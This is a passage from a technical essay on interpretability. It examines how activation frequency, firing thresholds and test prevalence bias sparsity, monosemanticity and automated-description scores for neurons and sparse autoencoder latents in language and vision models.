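We can calculate how much they change from the activation frequencies alone. A latent that is active on a share *p* of tokens has a probability of *p*² of being active on both of two tokens chosen at random. The expected number of latents that the two tokens share is therefore the sum of *p*² over all latents. Compare two invented SAEs, each with 16,000 latents and an average of 100 active per token:

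| SAE | Active per token | Shared by two random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All latents active equally often | 100 | 0.6 |
| 40 latents always active, the rest equally often | 100 | 40.2 |

If every active latent has the same output, the two SAEs get the same score on any measure of population sparseness. But in the second SAE, 40 of the 100 active latents are the same on every token. Because those 40 are always active, they can carry information only through how strongly they activate.

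Real SAEs have some latents that are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper identifies a group of latents that raise or lower the model's scores for large sets of next tokens with the same first letter. At layer 25, this group had 114 latents, 21 of which were dense. Those 21 made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. Together, these would account for at least 10 active latents on an average token.

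Dense latents raise the overlap between tokens, but discarding them all would remove some that have a recognisable function. A latent that promotes words beginning with "b" would be expected to be active often, because there are many such words. The evidence covers only what these latents promote, so some may also be active where such a word is unlikely.

### How many neurons a language model needs

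MLP neurons rarely have an activation of exactly zero, so deciding which ones count as active requires another rule. Tigges and colleagues ranked them by activation strength. In their mixture-of-experts model, the MLP in each layer is divided into blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero caused the 2.9% rise in prediction loss mentioned earlier.

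The result is good evidence that most neurons matter little on any one token, because it depends on the model's performance and not just on the distribution of activations. The number 320 is less certain, because it comes from ranking neurons by activation alone. In the SwiGLU formula, doubling the weights *u* doubles a neuron's activation, and halving its output weights cancels the change exactly. The neuron then ranks higher even though the model computes the same thing. A better ranking might keep fewer neurons for the same loss.

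The count also left out each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and from which Tigges and colleagues removed no neurons. According to inneratom-ai, including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

inneratom-ai then measured the share needed in 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts) and six mixture-of-experts, with the same limit on loss. The share fell with size in all four dense families, for example from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose:

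| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are real. The share is closer to population sparseness, while the number matters more for tracing everything that happens on a token. These are totals over all layers, and larger models tend to have more layers. In a pair of mixture-of-experts Granite models, most of the increase came from the extra layers.

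The share of neurons needed can fall without neurons becoming more selective, because dead neurons, which never activate, lower the share without changing the others. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found more dead neurons in larger models. If 43% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were never needed and all of those in the smallest were needed at some point, this alone would explain the fall. Voita and colleagues studied older models, so the true figure for Gemma 3 could be far lower. They also found that larger models had more neurons that detect particular tokens, which would be a real increase in selectivity.

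Setting neurons to zero also removes any constant output that later layers depend on, which can make unselective neurons look important, as in the image classifiers discussed earlier. Arora and colleagues avoided this by setting each removed neuron to its average activation over a dataset. With this method, they found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct singular or plural verb.

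That figure isn't comparable with the counts per token above, because Arora and colleagues tested one grammatical choice in sentences built from four templates, whereas prediction loss covers everything the model predicts. Averaging over such similar sentences could also preserve activity the sentences share, as well as each neuron's constant output. Repeating the 23-model comparison with averages instead of zeros would show how many of the neurons were needed only for their constant output.

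### Whether the same neurons are kept each time

We can't tell from the number of neurons kept whether they change from token to token. Suppose two tokens go to the same experts in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. If the rule keeps all 4,096 neurons equally often, the two tokens will share about 25 of their 320 neurons on average. If it always keeps the same 320, they will share all of them. inneratom-ai's post reports how many neurons each model needs but not how many of those neurons tokens share.

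Indirect evidence suggests that the strongest neurons change from token to token. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd. A neuron that matters mainly in these ranges matters on about 6% of tokens, which is close to the 7.8% of neurons kept on each token, as we would expect if different neurons were strongest on different tokens. However, the finding describes neurons in general, so a minority could still be among the strongest on nearly every token.

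Anyone repeating the experiment could easily measure the overlap by recording how often the rule keeps each neuron, summing the squares of those frequencies, and dividing by the number of neurons kept per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they should do this separately for each expert's tokens. Tokens sent to different experts can't share neurons, so pooling them would make the kept neurons seem to change more than they do.

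Even a low overlap would not prove that the neurons respond to the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends largely or entirely on a token's position. Their activity would differ between the start and end of a document. A better test would compare tokens at the same position and check whether those from texts on similar subjects share more active neurons than those from unrelated texts.

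## Where the line for "firing" is drawn

To study what activates a unit, we need a rule for when it counts as active. For an SAE latent, any output above zero will do, but MLP neurons rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Many monosemanticity scores measure the similarity of the inputs on which a unit fires. The rule for selecting those inputs can make such a score depend on how often the unit fires, even if the similarity measure does not.

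Suppose we run a million tokens through a model. One unit fires on 0.1% of them and another on 10%. If we pick the top 1% of tokens for each unit, each set has 10,000 tokens. The rare unit fires on only 1,000 of the tokens in its set. The other 9,000 are chosen arbitrarily from the tokens where it doesn't fire, which all tie at zero. The frequent unit's set contains only the strongest tenth of its firings.

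If the rare unit fires only on chess, two tokens drawn from its set both come from its firings only 1% of the time, so the average similarity within the set is close to that of random text. The frequent unit could still get a perfect score if it responded to chess in the strongest tenth of its firings and to cookery, law and football in the rest. This rule favours units that fire often, whereas sparseness formulas favour units that fire rarely.

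Picking a fixed number of top inputs has the same problem. If the number is 20, a unit that fires five times is also judged on 15 inputs where it doesn't fire, while the unit that fires often is judged only on the strongest 0.02% of its firings.

### Cutting at a fraction of the maximum

Another rule keeps every input that drives the unit above some fraction of its largest activation, such as half. This excludes silent inputs, but the threshold depends on a single extreme value. If a unit typically fires at between 2 and 4 but reaches 50 on one odd token, only that token passes.

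The maximum also tends to grow with the number of firings. If the heights follow an exponential distribution, the largest of 1,000 firings averages 7.5 times the mean height, and the largest of 100,000 averages 12.1 times. A cut at half the maximum then keeps about 2.4% of the 1,000 firings but 0.24% of the 100,000. Running the rare unit on 100 times as much text would therefore raise its cut, even though the unit hasn't changed.

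The table applies four rules to the two units, again with exponential heights and a million tokens.

| Rule | Unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens | Unit that fires on 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | All 1,000 firings | All 100,000 firings |
| Top 1% of tokens | All 1,000 firings and 9,000 silent tokens | Strongest 10,000 firings |
| Above half the maximum | Strongest 24 or so | Strongest 240 or so |
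| Above the unit's mean activation | Strongest 999 | Strongest 90,500 |

The mean activation includes tokens where the unit is silent, so it is barely above zero for the rarely active unit. For a unit that is always active, with the same distribution of nonzero activations, a threshold at the mean would keep only 37% of tokens.

### Four scores and their rules

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoided a fixed number of top images because units differ in how specialised they are. Their MonoSemanticity score uses every image and weights it by the unit's activation, after rescaling the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For rescaled activations *aₙ* and *aₘ* on images *n* and *m*,

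MonoSemanticity score = sum of (*aₙ* × *aₘ* × *sₙₘ*) ÷ sum of (*aₙ* × *aₘ*)

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The similarity *sₙₘ* is the cosine between the two images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a separate image model, the encoder.

The Tversky score is the coherence score from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. It needs no encoder. A latent counts as active on an image if its output exceeds its own mean output on the training data. For two images that activate the latent,

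overlap = number of latents active on both images ÷ number active on at least one

The score is the average overlap across up to 1,000 random pairs.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, relied on a judge instead of a similarity formula. They collected the inputs that activated a unit and, if there were more than ten, drew ten at random. The judge then looked for the largest group that a single concept, attribute or pattern could explain:

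coherent share = size of the largest coherent group ÷ number of inputs examined

Another language model did the judging for language models, with manual checks, and people did it for image generators. In the SAE design that Hu and colleagues propose, a latent is active only when its input rises above a learned positive threshold or falls below a learned negative one. Otherwise it outputs zero. A latent that represents one concept with positive values and another with negative values could therefore look incoherent.

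Semantic entropy, from *TopK Language Models*, keeps the vocabulary tokens whose average activation exceeds 70% of the 99.9th percentile of all such averages. It then sorts the cosine similarities between the kept tokens into 1,000 bins and calculates

semantic entropy = −(sum of *pᵢ* × log₂ *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the weighted share of pairs in bin *i*. Low values are supposed to mean that the tokens are related.

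### Units that are always on

If a unit's rescaled activation is about the same on every image, every pair of images gets about the same weight. The MonoSemanticity score is then close to the encoder's average similarity between random images, regardless of which images activate the unit most.

A unit with a clear preference can get the same result. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for the 50 koala pictures in a set of 50,000 and 0 for the rest. If pairs of koala pictures have an average similarity of 0.8, the unit's score is 0.8. But if one of the other pictures makes it output −1, rescaling moves the resting level from 0 to 0.5. The koala pairs then make up only about four millionths of the total weight, and the score falls to roughly the encoder's average.

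The appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* suggests that this happened to the units without an SAE. These were single coordinates of the residual stream in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and were active on every image. With one encoder, they averaged 0.0135 in every layer tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With a second encoder, they averaged 0.48, as did coordinates of a different model, SigLIP.

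The scores of these coordinates therefore mostly reflect the choice of encoder. Pach and colleagues show one coordinate whose top images include both mobile phones and rulers, and those images are better evidence that the coordinate is polysemantic than its score is. To compare coordinates with SAE latents fairly, we would need to subtract each coordinate's resting level and score its two poles separately.

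The encoder's average also affects the scores of SAE latents. In one layer, the latents of an SAE as wide as the layer averaged 0.14 with the first encoder and 0.60 with the second. If we rescale the scores so that random pairs get 0 and identical images get 1, the averages become 0.13 and 0.23. The remaining difference shows that the encoders also differ in which images they score as alike.

If the activations of an always-on latent are symmetrical around their mean, the latent passes the Tversky score's cut on about half of inputs. Its score is then close to the overlap between random images, except that every pair being compared shares at least this latent. If each image has ten active latents and the pair shares no others, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents per image, it is 1/127, or 0.008.

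That difference is large for this score, which averaged 0.084 in one SAE with 32 active latents. It favors SAEs with fewer active latents and explains part of the higher coherence reported for those with ten. Leaving the latent out of its own comparisons would remove the effect.

To score the coherent share of a unit that is always on, the judge looks at ten random inputs. If four of them are words such as "the" and "of", and the judge accepts grammatical words as a common pattern, the unit scores 0.4. The score therefore depends on how general a pattern the judge accepts.

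If a neuron has the same average activation for every vocabulary token, every token passes the cutoff, and the neuron's semantic entropy describes the vocabulary as a whole rather than the neuron. This might be why semantic entropy stayed between 4.3 and 4.4 bits across the layers of an ordinary language model, while token entropy varied much more.

The entropy also depends on how widely the similarities are spread, not on whether they are high or low. Suppose the 1,000 bins cover cosines from −1 to 1. If the similarities between unrelated tokens formed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, the entropy would be about 6 bits. Related tokens with similarities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 would give 7.6 bits, so the related set would look less coherent than the unrelated one.

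### Units that hardly ever fire

A latent that fires on only one image has no pair of images to compare, so *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives that latent a MonoSemanticity score of 0. If a latent fires on two images, the weights cancel and the score is the similarity of those two images.

Unlike the class selectivity index, the MonoSemanticity score doesn't rise on average when a random unit fires less. Each pair is an unbiased sample of the encoder's similarities, so the expected score stays the same and only its spread grows. Chance has little effect on averages over many latents, but it can distort the highest and lowest scores.

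In their main comparison, Pach and colleagues used the highest score in each set of units. In one layer, the best latent scored 0.66 in an SAE as wide as the layer and 1.00 in one 64 times wider. In the wider SAE, about 23 of 65,536 latents were active per image, so the average latent fired on only 18 of the 50,000 test images. A score of 1.00 requires almost identical embeddings, so it probably came from a latent that fired on a few near-duplicates.

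The lowest scores give firmer evidence. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a faster way to calculate the MonoSemanticity score, using the sum of a unit's rescaled activations, *u*, the sum of their squares, *v*, and the activation-weighted sum of the embeddings, *w*:

MonoSemanticity score = (|*w*|² − *v*) ÷ (*u*² − *v*)

Since |*w*|² can't be negative, the score can't fall below −1/(*u*²/*v* − 1). The ratio *u*²/*v* is the number of images multiplied by the activity fraction, and for an on-off unit it equals the number of firings. The worst latent in the wider SAE scored −0.11, which is possible only if this ratio is about ten or less, so its activity was concentrated on very few of the 50,000 images.

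The averages are better evidence that the SAEs found groups of similar images. In the same layer, the mean score was 0.14 in the narrowest SAE, 0.21 in SAEs 8 and 16 times wider, and 0.17 in the widest. All are far above the 0.0135 expected for random pairs.

Activation frequency can still affect the average scores, because latents that fire on fewer images can cover narrower subjects. Pictures of poodles are more alike than pictures of dogs, so a latent for dogs would score lower than one for poodles, although each responds to a single concept. When Pach and colleagues varied the number of active latents per image, the mean score was 0.37 with one, 0.19 with ten and 0.07 with 50. The SAE with one active latent also explained only 31% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50.

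Rare latents can drop out of the Tversky score. One SAE, trained on the vision-language model BLIP2, had 11,264 latents, with ten active per image. Only 630 exceeded their training mean on any test image, although 98% had activated in training. The published averages exclude latents that score zero, so the average for this SAE describes about 6% of its latents. An SAE a quarter as wide had 670 latents that met the same threshold, so comparing the two averages gives little information about the thousands of extra latents in the wider one.

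The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores were positively correlated in every SAE tested, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.93. The Tversky score's strong negative correlations mentioned earlier, often beyond −0.9, are with the variance among embeddings of the images that activate a latent. A coherent latent should have low variance, so these correlations support the Tversky score. Part of the agreement may come from breadth, since a latent for a broad subject would do worse on all these measures.

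The coherent share is biased upwards for units with few firings, because it takes the largest group. Suppose a unit has two unrelated jobs and does each half the time:

| Inputs examined | Average coherent share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |

Limiting the sample to ten inputs makes the bias the same for every unit that fires at least ten times, which probably includes most of the latents that Hu and colleagues could have sampled. For one of their models, they extracted 300,000 representations per layer and trained SAEs with about 221,000 latents, 50 of them active at a time, so a latent fires 68 times on average. The limit also makes the scores less precise. If 70% of a unit's firings share a concept, its score varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

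Hu and colleagues' main result on monosemanticity may still depend partly on how often latents fire. Across 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE design, the coherent share correlated at 0.71 with "stability", a measure of whether latents remain distinguishable when several are active together. The permitted overlap between latents' directions shrinks as more of them are active, from 1/19 with ten active to 1/99 with 50. An SAE with fewer active latents can therefore be more stable by definition, and its latents also fire less often. Comparing SAE designs with equal numbers of active latents would show how much of the correlation remains.

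The formula for semantic entropy doesn't specify whether the percentile covers one neuron's averages or those of a whole layer, and the result depends on which it is. If it covers one neuron, the 99.9th percentile in a vocabulary of 32,000 is roughly the 32nd-highest average. A neuron that fires once has an average of zero for every token but one, so the cutoff is zero and only that token is above it. The neuron's entropy is then 0, the best possible score, even if the neuron fired at random. If the percentile covers the whole layer, a quiet neuron may have no tokens above the cutoff and therefore no score.

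### Strong and weak activations

The MonoSemanticity score has no cut-off, but its weights have a similar effect. A pair of images that each activate a unit at half its maximum gets a quarter of the weight of a pair at the maximum. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent whose strongest activations were for polar bears and ice, while its weaker ones included sports and food. The latent still had the 426th-highest score in its SAE.

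They then added the score to the SAE's training objective. The same latent now responded mostly to bears at every activation strength, yet its rank fell to 592nd, presumably because other latents had improved more. This training also raised class purity, the share of images activating a latent that belong to its most common class, from 0.152 to 0.723 in the best case. Purity has its own frequency bias, because a latent that fires on only one image always scores 1. The gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the latents fired.

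Pach and colleagues checked their score against human judgement, but only with the images that activated each unit most strongly. They showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority choice matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

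The coherent share, by contrast, mostly reflects weak activations, because most of a unit's firings are weak. For the frequent unit in the earlier example, only 0.24% of firings exceed half the maximum, so a random sample of ten has about a 2% chance of including one. An audit based on the unit's strongest activations would therefore use almost entirely different text from one based on random firings. The two audits could reach opposite conclusions about whether the unit is monosemantic, and both could be correct for the text they used.

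### From almost no interpretable neurons to nine in ten

The same issue affects Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B mainly do one thing. That figure includes poles that also have minor functions involving related subjects. Another 7% or so do two related things, and 2–4% are still unexplained.

Cammarata notes that it matters both how low the line is set and whether it is a percentile or a fraction of the strongest activation. A lower line tends to include related subjects. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would rather trust each neuron's own range of activation than apply one standard to all of them.

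The choice between the two kinds of line matters most for neurons that respond to rare subjects. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns the *Titanic*. If we examine the top 3% of a neuron's activations, at most one in 3,000 of those tokens can be about the ship, so the neuron will look very mixed even if it responds to every mention. A cut at half the maximum activation might pick out those mentions almost perfectly, which would make the same neuron look monosemantic.

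The essay gives no estimates at other thresholds, so we can't tell how much the 90% figure would change. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. That is also the total for poles with one job or two related jobs, so we can't use it to measure the effect of changing the threshold.

The 2023 estimates were very different. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study, the median neuron scored zero, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

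Thresholds could account for some of the gap, but the studies differ in other ways too. Qwen3-32B is a much larger and newer model, and its neurons may be more selective. Cammarata also counts poles instead of whole neurons, which can raise the share with one job. The studies also judge success differently. The "one main job" standard allows for offshoots, whereas the OpenAI project tested written descriptions, and a poor description can make a clear neuron look uninterpretable.

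Better tools can also reveal a job that earlier ones missed. One of Cammarata's tools made the *Titanic* neuron appear to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Auditing the 2023 models with today's tools and counting their neurons in the same way at several thresholds would show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

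## Scores that test a written description of a unit

In automated interpretability, one language model reads texts that make a unit fire and writes a description of what they have in common, such as "mentions of chess openings". A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict when the unit will fire on new texts. The description score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activations.

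The score depends on the unit, its description, and prevalence, which is the share of test texts that make the unit fire. Most units fire so rarely that a small random sample of texts would contain few or no firings. Researchers therefore add texts known to activate the unit, which makes prevalence much higher in the test than in ordinary text.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the estimated and real activations. The 2023 OpenAI project mentioned above used this method for neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that simulation is expensive and needs a fairly capable judge, and that newer methods simplify the task to telling activating examples from non-activating ones.

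In detection, the judge predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the unit fires on those tokens. For a latent that fires on "rook" in articles about chess, a judge doing simulation should give "rook" a high value and the other words zero. In detection, the judge should say yes to any chess passage that contains "rook", but in fuzzing it should say yes only if "rook" is highlighted.

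According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of neurons and latents, the negative examples for its fuzzing score are passages that don't activate the latent, with random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as in the activating passages. If a latent responds to rooks, a judge given the description "text about chess" could therefore answer almost every question correctly just by checking whether the passage is about chess. Highlighting the wrong words in chess passages would better test whether the description identifies the right token.

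### How prevalence changes the score

Recall is the share of firings that the description catches, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Take a description that catches 90% of the texts that make a unit fire and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test of 1,000 texts, half of which make the unit fire, the judge flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so precision is 0.95. If the unit fires on only 0.1% of texts, then 100,000 texts include 100 that make it fire. The judge catches 90 of these but also flags 4,995 others, so precision is 0.018. For a prevalence *π*,

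precision = (recall × *π*) ÷ (recall × *π* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *π*))

The table applies several common measures to the same description. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of texts that the judge flags correctly divided by the number that are flagged, make the unit fire, or both. Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on texts that make the unit fire and its accuracy on texts that don't.

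| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Overlap | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 for always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.002 |

In this example, the description's accuracy hardly changes with the share of texts that make the unit fire. But a judge that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.5 when half the texts make the unit fire and 0.999 when only 0.1% do. In the second case, the description's accuracy of 0.95 is worse than that of always answering "no".

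Prevalence differs between tests even when they use the same method. EleutherAI's detection test uses five activating examples drawn from deciles of the latent's activation strength, plus 20 random examples that don't activate it. If this means five from each decile, 50 of the 70 examples are positive, and always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83.

Recall, specificity (the share of non-firing texts that the judge does not flag), balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve do not depend on prevalence. The ROC curve applies when the judge gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no, and it plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for "yes" changes. The area under it is the probability that the judge gives a random firing text a higher score than a random non-firing one, so guessing scores 0.5.

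Neuroscientists use the same area to measure how well a neuron's spike count separates two kinds of stimulus. The area is the probability that a presentation of one kind produces more spikes than a presentation of the other, with ties counting as half. Adding a constant to every response, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change their order, so the area avoids the resting-level problem of contrast indices. However, it uses the neuron's response to predict the stimulus, which is the reverse of what a description score does.

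### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that measures that ignore prevalence can miss serious faults in descriptions of rare units, although such measures would allow fair comparisons between rare and frequent units.

One study tested 18 measures by altering correct descriptions. One test made the description too broad by adding random inputs to the set it covered until the set doubled in size. The other made it too narrow by removing half of its inputs at random. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

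For a simulated unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs its description covers lowered precision by 0.5 and F1 by 0.33, but balanced accuracy by only 0.0005. The broader description produces one false alarm for every real firing. Balanced accuracy barely falls because it measures false alarms as a share of the inputs on which the unit is silent, and there are 999 of these for every firing. For a unit that fires on 10% of inputs, the same change lowered balanced accuracy by 0.056.

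Only F1, overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Recall could not detect overly broad descriptions, because a description that fits every input also fits every input that activates the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues note that most studies with human raters nevertheless measure recall or something similar. Measuring recall takes less work, because people need to check only the inputs that activate the unit.

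The ROC area in the neuroscientists' direction had the opposite weakness. At a frequency of 0.1%, removing half of the description's inputs lowered the area by only 0.0003. A neuron that fires equally on chess and cookery, and on nothing else, would have an area close to 1 for either subject against all other text, because it is silent on almost all of that text. Comparing chess directly with cookery would give an area of 0.5, showing that the neuron doesn't distinguish them.

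Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known functions to test how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation averaged 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, F1 and overlap 0.81, and recall 0.67. Most of these units were in a network's final layer, where each one stands for a known label, so the measures could rank differently for hidden neurons.

F1 and overlap can detect broad descriptions because they depend on prevalence, but they do this properly only if the unit fires as often in the test set as in ordinary text. It takes less work to measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a test set with extra firings, then use the formula above to calculate precision at the unit's real frequency.

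The calculation needs many negative examples when the unit rarely fires. If a judge makes no mistakes on 20 negatives, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). When a unit fires on 0.1% of texts and recall is 0.9, precision exceeds one half only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.09%. Establishing this with the same confidence would take around 3,300 negatives without a mistake.

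The relevant frequency also depends on the length of the texts. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, scattered at random, fires at least once in 12% of 128-token passages. If its firings cluster in a few documents, it fires in a smaller share of passages.

### Mixing the strongest firings with random text

Correlation passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests when they sampled inputs evenly, but simulation often uses top-and-random sampling. Half of the examples are among those that activate the unit most strongly, and the other half are random. With 25 of each, correlation no longer reliably detected descriptions that were too broad.

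A sample of 25 random inputs rarely includes any that an overly broad description wrongly flags. If a unit fires on 0.1% of inputs, a description twice as broad as it should be wrongly flags another 0.1%. About 97.5% of the time, none of these is among the 25, so the description gets the same score as the correct one.

A description much broader than the unit's actual behavior can still score well. Suppose a unit fires only on chess openings, which appear in 0.1% of texts, and the description is "games and sport", which covers 10%. If both the unit and the judge give on-off answers, the correlation is about 0.09 on ordinary text. But on a sample of 25 firing texts and 25 random ones, the judge wrongly marks only two or three texts, and the correlation is about 0.9. EleutherAI warns that simulation is biased towards recall. A simulator with a broad explanation could mark the token "stop" in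 every context and still correlate highly with the unit.

### What random text makes easy

Tests that Tigges and colleagues ran at Goodfire in November 2026 produced some of the most favourable results for neurons. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. A judge using these descriptions was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when tested against random text.

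This is strong evidence that the descriptions contain information about the neurons, provided that the test had similar numbers of firing and non-firing passages. It is weaker evidence of high precision. If the judge was right on 95% of each kind of passage, and the neuron fires in 1% of ordinary passages, only 16% of the judge's positive predictions on ordinary text would be correct.

Random negatives are also easy because they are rarely about anything close to the unit's subject. For example, a neuron might fire only on Colorado, which appears in 0.1% of passages, and have the description "American states", which appear in 4%. On a test with equal numbers of Colorado passages and random passages without Colorado, the description would be 98% accurate. If the negatives were passages about Utah and Texas, it would be 50% accurate. In ordinary text, 39 out of 40 passages that match the description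 would not make the neuron fire.

A high detection score also doesn't rule out a second function. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally fires for tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for one in 50 of the passages that make the neuron fire, a description that omitted them would lose only two percentage points of recall, or one point of accuracy on a balanced test. Scoring each function separately would give a clearer result.

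The same researchers ran a simulation test to measure how well a description can restore the model's predictions. They switched a neuron off, which makes the predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the prediction loss by 0.010, and simulation could reverse at most 0.008 of that, reversing 73% would lower the loss by about 0.006.

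Unlike correlation, this test gives more weight to errors that affect the model. However, the result covers the ranges where the neuron activates strongly. A broad description would produce most of its false positives on the many tokens where the neuron barely activates, so the 73% figure may not include their effect. Simulating every token and measuring the total change in loss would include it.

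The agents' descriptions were also good enough that new texts based on them made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This test doesn't depend on prevalence, but it can't detect a description that is too narrow. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to Colorado could write a text that makes it fire strongly, without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

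Paulo and Belrose removed the written description from the test. Their judge saw five short passages, four of which activated an SAE latent, and had to pick out the one that didn't. Across 105 latents, human judges were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the top decile of activation. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A language-model judge's scores for the latents had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

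This test fixes the proportion of positives, so differences in prevalence can't favour rare or frequent latents, but the choice of intruder still matters. Paulo and Belrose drew intruders from passages that activated other latents. Each of the SAEs they trained for the test has 32 latents active on every token, so practically any passage qualifies, and these intruders may be little harder to spot than random text. Passages that activate a latent with a similar direction or subject would make harder intruders.

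### Two scores for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes automated interpretability among its eight tests for comparing SAEs. One model writes a description of a latent from highlighted passages, and a judge uses it to predict which passages in a shuffled list will activate the latent. The positives include the passages with the highest activations and others sampled in proportion to their activation. The rest are random passages.

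The standard test uses 14 passages per latent: two that activate it most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random. If the random passages never activate the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, so 71% is the baseline for a score, rather than zero or 50%. A description that covers 10% of ordinary text would average about 93% with a perfect judge, even if the latent fires on only 0.1% of that text.

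The random passages are less likely to be true negatives when a latent fires often. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens is active somewhere in 72% of 128-token passages. If the benchmark labels those passages as positive, prevalence rises with the latent's frequency. If it labels them as negative, it lowers a good description's score for correct predictions. If it leaves them out, the remaining passages are an unusual sample of text.

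This could explain part of the benchmark's results. Karvonen and colleagues report higher automated interpretability scores for wider SAEs and for SAEs with fewer active latents. Both make the average latent fire less often. Going from 4,000 to 64,000 latents with the same number active per token cuts the average frequency by a factor of 16. Rare latents may really be easier to describe, but their subjects also stand out more from random passages. High scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found anything the model learned, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for random networks.

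*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* introduces the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which starts from a labelled concept instead of a description. It measures how accurately the best single latent detects the concept, how far accuracy falls without that latent, and how much other latents add. A monosemantic latent should detect the concept well by itself, and removing it should reduce accuracy to chance. Texts with the concept's label are positives and texts without it are negatives, whether or not they activate the latent.

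Prevalence is the share of texts in the data set that have the concept. A latent might be active on 90% of texts with the concept and 5% of the others. If half the texts have the concept, the latent's accuracy is 0.925. Without the latent, guessing gives 0.5, so accuracy falls by 0.425. If only 10% of texts have the concept, the latent's accuracy is 0.945, but always answering "no" gives 0.9, so the fall is 0.045. With plain accuracy, the same latent would look much less important in the second data set. Balancing the labels, or using balanced accuracy, would avoid this.

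The score also depends on how often the latent fires compared with the concept. On a balanced data set, a latent active on only 1% of texts can't have an accuracy above 0.51, even if all of those texts contain the concept. A latent for insults about someone's appearance could be perfectly monosemantic and still score badly as a detector of toxicity, because toxicity is a broader label. The same latent's rarity would raise its score on a sparseness formula.

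### Which latents count in the average

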